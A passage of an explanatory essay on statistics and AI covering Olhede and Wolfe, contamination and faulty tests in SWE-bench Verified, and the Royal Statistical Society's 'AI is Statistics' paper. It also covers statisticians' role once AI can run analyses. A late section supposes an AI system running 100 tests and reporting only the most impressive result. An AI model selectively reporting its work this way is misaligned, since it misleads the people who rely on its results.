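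There is also little basis for any guarantee about predictions for people who are unlike anyone else in the data. Olhede and Wolfe suggest it might sometimes be fairer to offer such a person the options available to the most similar part of the general population.

Olhede and Wolfe partly accept the argument that people can trust AI without understanding it, as they do engines and medicines, because it works. They think very good average performance may be enough for a minor decision, but someone refused a mortgage or parole most likely deserves a better explanation. They also point out that people expect engines and medicines to meet standards of safety and performance. The stakes are not always obvious from a single decision. A poor film recommendation is harmless, but a slightly unfair filter on job advertisements could deprive the same people of many opportunities over the years.

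### A later case: SWE-bench Verified

Several of these problems later turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 to test AI models. The tasks come from 12 public software projects written in Python. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix. It succeeds if its fix passes automatic tests that it has not seen.

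The predictive framework depends on testing a method on cases it has not yet seen, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified did not meet that condition. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The problems and their solutions were public, so they were in the training data. OpenAI compared this to showing students the exam in advance. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

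Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked. The 59.4% doesn't generalize to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, and those are more likely to be faulty. The review found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the share among the problems it didn't cover is unknown.

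A model scores higher if it has already seen the answers and lower if the tests reject correct work. A high score therefore overstated some abilities and understated others, and these faults do not show that the models were bad at programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some of the tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. Models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

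Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that companies use leaderboard scores to decide which tools to buy, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would have to disclose the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, along with any hidden requirements in the tests. They would also report a second score on any cleaned-up subset, so that buyers could see whether a model's lead depended on the faulty problems.

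## What place did they see for statisticians, and how has the profession responded?

Olhede and Wolfe set out four implications for statistics in their paper on the field's future, and two of them have more to do with people and law than with mathematics.

### Four implications and a warning

Many modern datasets describe human behaviour or contain personal information. Theoretical statisticians had traditionally left the details of human behaviour to others, and many had little training in the rules on such data. Olhede and Wolfe thought researchers could no longer develop methods without asking what data they may collect and how they may handle and store it.

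They also expected regulation to reach beyond privacy and storage to what people may do with data. One reason is that a long enough record can identify someone even without a name. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts have 2³³ possible combinations, about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Real facts overlap, so it would take more than 33 to single out everybody, but a company may hold thousands. The law can still restrict how data is used when hiding identities no longer works.

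Data had become more complicated. A neuroscientist may record a brain's blood flow with functional magnetic resonance imaging and, at the same time, its electrical activity with electroencephalography. Each observation is then a series of three-dimensional images plus a set of fast electrical traces, and the statistician has to model how the two are related.

Finally, found data rarely satisfy the textbook assumption that observations are independent and identically distributed. This means that one observation gives no information about another, and that all of them follow the same probability distribution. Dependence can be very costly. If each of *n* observations has variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

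*σ*²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose 10,000 sensors in one city all react a little to the same weather, so that *r* is 0.01. The bracket is then about 101, and the 10,000 readings give only as much information as about 99 independent ones. Adding more sensors can never raise that number above 100. An analyst who assumed independence would report a margin of error ten times too small.

Olhede and Wolfe concluded that their field would either meet these challenges or "risk rapidly becoming irrelevant to the future of data science and artificial intelligence". The warning is hard to test because they gave no date or measure of irrelevance. Such warnings were not unusual at the time. In her slides *Statistics at a Crossroads* (2019), Nancy Reid quoted a workshop description that mentioned both a chance for statistics to become the major player in data science and "a non-ignorable risk to make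 ourselves obsolete". The US National Science Foundation funded the workshop.

### Traces of the article

Searches for *The AI spring of 2018* by title, authors and identifier found library records but no work that cites or discusses it. Olhede and Wolfe did not cite it in their August 2018 paper, although they cited their 2017 column on liability. They may have settled the references before the article came out. As of March 2025, EconPapers, an index of economics research, counted one citation of their paper on the future of statistics. The real number is probably higher, because the index covers only part of the literature.

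The article's few citations are weak evidence that nobody read it, because most magazine readers don't write papers. In April 2017, Olhede and Rodrigues published a similar column in *Significance* about fairness and transparency in algorithms. The Royal Statistical Society quoted a long passage from it later that year in its evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI. The passage discussed when good performance can justify a lack of transparency.

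### From skills to "a core element"

Most of the Society's advice to the Lords was about skills and funding. The Society wanted more students to continue with mathematics after the age of 16 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where fewer did so than in comparable countries. It also wanted all young people to have the chance to analyse real data. It asked the new national research funder to treat statistics, data science and AI as priorities across all disciplines, and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute support a much wider network of universities.

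The Royal Statistical Society also called data science a young profession with few standards and offered to help develop them. It thought that people badly affected by an algorithm in hiring or job appraisal should be able to appeal. As an example of what goes wrong, it quoted Google DeepMind, an AI company that received patient data from a London hospital and later admitted underestimating the rules on such data. The Society gave this advice before Olhede and Wolfe made their points about human data and regulation, which it closely matches.

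In 2017 the Society described AI, data science and statistics as neighbouring fields. Other statisticians soon tied statistics more closely to AI. Lowe's one-page article in *Significance*, *"Artificial Intelligence", or Statistics?* (2019), explained the statistical underpinnings of AI. A year later, Friedrich and colleagues wrote that statistics might even count as "a core element of AI".

Friedrich and colleagues divide a study into stages, from the research question through design and data collection to analysis and interpretation. They argue that AI developers concentrate on the analysis and often neglect the other stages. The Apple Heart Study, which tested whether a watch could detect an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, had more than 400,000 participants. Their average age was 41, yet the condition occurs almost exclusively in people over 65.

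Another of their examples shows why a low error rate can mislead. The German Federal Police tested automatic face recognition at a Berlin railway station, and in the first phase the system wrongly flagged 0.67% of passers-by as wanted offenders. If 100,000 people walked through and the system caught all ten wanted offenders among them, it would also flag about 670 innocent people. Only about one alarm in 68 would be correct, and officers would need to know this before deciding how to respond to an alarm.

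Statisticians then began to argue for a larger role in AI teams. Kampakis and Coleman (2024), in *AI: statisticians must have a seat at the table*, complained that big companies present small gains over their competitors as major achievements without standard significance tests. If one model answers 72% of 500 test questions correctly and another answers 70% of a different 500, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. Comparing the models question by question on the same test may give a clearer answer.

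Kampakis and Coleman also want statisticians to monitor made-up answers, measure bias and run long-term studies of AI's effects on jobs and inequality. They call blowing one's own trumpet "an absolute requirement". In his presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, *The devil, the detail, and the data*, Garrett (2024) described a growing role for statisticians as advocates for well-defined data. In *"Hello, I'm an AI phronestician…"*, Browne, Mawdsley and colleagues (2025) proposed a new profession for evaluating AI, named after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

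### "AI is Statistics"

On 2 March 2026 the Royal Statistical Society published a position paper, *AI is Statistics*. It describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as complex statistical models that learn patterns from text and repeatedly predict the next word. On this view, a chatbot that invents a source is working normally, because it produces likely text whether or not it is true. The Society concludes that people who use AI in hiring, health care or the courts need to think more like statisticians.

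The Society's nine recommendations follow from this. It says the government should teach statistical thinking in its AI training, which the Society found covered only how to use particular companies' products, and schools should teach statistical thinking as part of digital literacy. Anyone who uses AI for a high-stakes decision should check whether the cases resemble the system's training data and show how well the system works on cases that do not. Regulators should ask for measures of uncertainty, results for subgroups and tests of robustness. The Society also wants the government to invest in evaluation methods. It cites as a precedent the British programme for assessing medical treatments, set up after medical research outgrew the existing ways of judging costs and benefits in the early 1990s.

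The title is too strong. In a footnote, the Society concedes that AI also draws heavily on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimisation and computer science, so the same reasoning would justify a paper called "AI is Computing". Calling a model a next-word predictor describes how it produces text, but doesn't establish how capable it is. Most of the recommendations are still sound, though, whether or not AI is statistics. For example, a police force that uses live face recognition should know how often it fails for different groups.

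Some statisticians blamed their own way of talking for the lack of attention. In Real World Data Science's panel discussion *RWDS Big Questions* (2026), one speaker said that statisticians were too interested in the mechanics and that "nobody cares how you made the sausage".

### The case against the profession

Better publicity would not help much if statisticians lacked the skills, which was a central worry at a discussion during the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, a large US conference. Donoho, Kang and colleagues published the record in January 2026 as *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI*. They write in the introduction that many of the field's practices, institutions and training programmes were not designed for the scale, speed and engineering of modern AI.

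Eric Xing, a computer scientist, made this point most forcefully. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text with few assumptions about how the data arose. They use low-precision arithmetic, drop data points that cause numerical errors, and spread the work across huge numbers of processors. They also do without hidden Markov models, which explain a sequence of words by a chain of unseen states. Friedrich and colleagues cited these models in 2020 as a statistical method used with great success in speech recognition and translation, but the example was outdated within a few years.

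Xing accused many statisticians of preferring elegant theory to useful results. He asked whether someone who has safely poured a glass of water 100 times also needs to present equations of fluid dynamics. To him, rigour means "matching experience reliably and repeatedly, with or without equations".

He is right that people can establish that something is reliable without understanding its mechanism, but they need statistics to say how reliable it is. If the chance of a spill is *p*, the chance of 100 clean pours in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3%. So a hundred successes cannot rule out a spill rate of one in 33. That rate hardly matters when pouring water, but a similar failure rate would matter for a surgical robot. The calculation also assumes that future pours will be like past ones.

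Other panellists accepted much of the criticism. David Donoho called practically every point Xing made "solid gold", and he doubted that departments could add data science to statistics just by changing their names. Abel Rodriguez said that departments did not regularly teach basic software engineering or tools for tracking changes to code. He added that universities prefer to hire people who invent methods, which discourages doctoral students from collecting and cleaning data.

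Those who replied defended particular skills rather than the profession's habits. Xihong Lin said that for big data "bias is much more important than variance", and gave the example of scores that predict disease from a person's genes. Researchers had done 86% of the underlying genetic studies in European populations, and the scores were only about half as accurate for Asian populations as for Europeans, and a quarter as accurate for African populations. This is strong evidence against Xing's suggestion that collecting more data may be better than cleaning and labelling them, at least when the extra data come from the same populations.

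Lin also admitted to wrongly assuming, when ChatGPT appeared, that it must be overfitting, which means learning the accidents of its training examples instead of a general pattern, because it had so many adjustable numbers. Statisticians traditionally expect errors on new cases to fall as a model grows and then rise again. In very large models the errors may fall a second time, a pattern called double descent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) likewise concedes that classical principles are no longer enough to explain or predict how modern AI models behave, and treats this as a reason to develop new theory. Engineers built modern AI before statisticians could explain it, though statisticians may well do so eventually. Lin compared the situation to a well-known method for survival data that David Cox proposed about ten years before anyone worked out its theory.

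Because no doctoral programme has time to teach everything, Dan Nettleton suggested that departments reduce what every statistician must know and let students specialise in different directions, so that together they would know more. Bhramar Mukherjee wanted every student to take at least an introductory course in deep learning, and told colleagues to accept that they were unlikely to build better language models. Their departments could hire more engineers, and statisticians could still design the sampling, quantify the uncertainty and compare AI systems, which is a smaller but more believable role than the slogan "AI is Statistics" suggests.

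### Statistics when AI can do the analysis

By August 2026, some statisticians had stopped defending their profession by pointing to what machines could not do. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, call that defence unstable because technical progress may overtake it. They start instead from what they call a statistical warrant, the reasons and conditions under which a result supports a particular claim. A warrant has ten parts, including the question, how the data came about, the assumptions, the uncertainty, the consequences of errors and the people responsible.

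Their main mathematical point is that computing power cannot recover information that the data do not contain. If two different states of the world would produce exactly the same data, no method can reliably tell which one is real. They illustrate this with missing answers. In any survey,

overall share = (share among those who answered × response rate) + (share among the rest × non-response rate)

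Suppose 60% of patients answer a questionnaire and 70% of those say they have recovered. That is 42% of all patients. Any number of the 40% who did not answer may also have recovered, so the overall share is between 42% and 82%. Sending the questionnaire to a million more patients would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. An AI system could suggest reasonable assumptions about the missing patients or propose a way to contact some of them, but it could not determine their answers from the data.

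Sosa and Betancourt also warn that AI has made analyses much easier to produce than to check. Suppose a system runs 100 independent tests on data with no real effects and reports only the most impressive result. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, but a reader who sees only the reported result can't tell that the other 99 tests were run.

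This argument is a stronger case for statistics than for statisticians. Sosa and Betancourt accept that future AI systems may contribute to every part of a warrant, and that people without the title of statistician can do the work. They consider it indispensable that the work be done and that identifiable people and institutions be accountable for the results.

Gorst-Rasmussen (2026), in *Statistical Leadership of What?*, bases his case for the profession on that last condition. Gorst-Rasmussen, who works for the drug company Novo Nordisk, observes that lists of what only statisticians can do get shorter with each new model. He imagines a colleague bringing him a complete, carefully worded AI analysis and asking whether they can make its claim, when he doesn't know how many ways of dividing the data the system tried. A model "can supply an account, but it cannot owe one", he writes, because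 it has no position to defend later and loses nothing if it turns out to be wrong.

A statistician asked to approve a finished analysis would have to reconstruct the choices behind it to answer for it honestly, which would use up the time AI saved. Gorst-Rasmussen would rather have statisticians join the discussion earlier and help design the systems, even where that shrinks their role. If a model were right 99% of the time, people might treat it like a calibrated instrument, but somebody would still have to decide which cases were ordinary enough to trust it with.

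He admits that this responsibility does not belong to statisticians alone, since a company could make a doctor or an engineer answer for the claim instead. He replies that they can rarely do this well, but here he relies again on the argument from expertise, which he had found so fragile. If an AI could explain the statistics well enough for the doctor to defend them, the company might not need a statistician for that claim. He also worries that companies may not want one, because statistical discipline often seems to slow them down and AI offers them "a very able calculator that does not complain".
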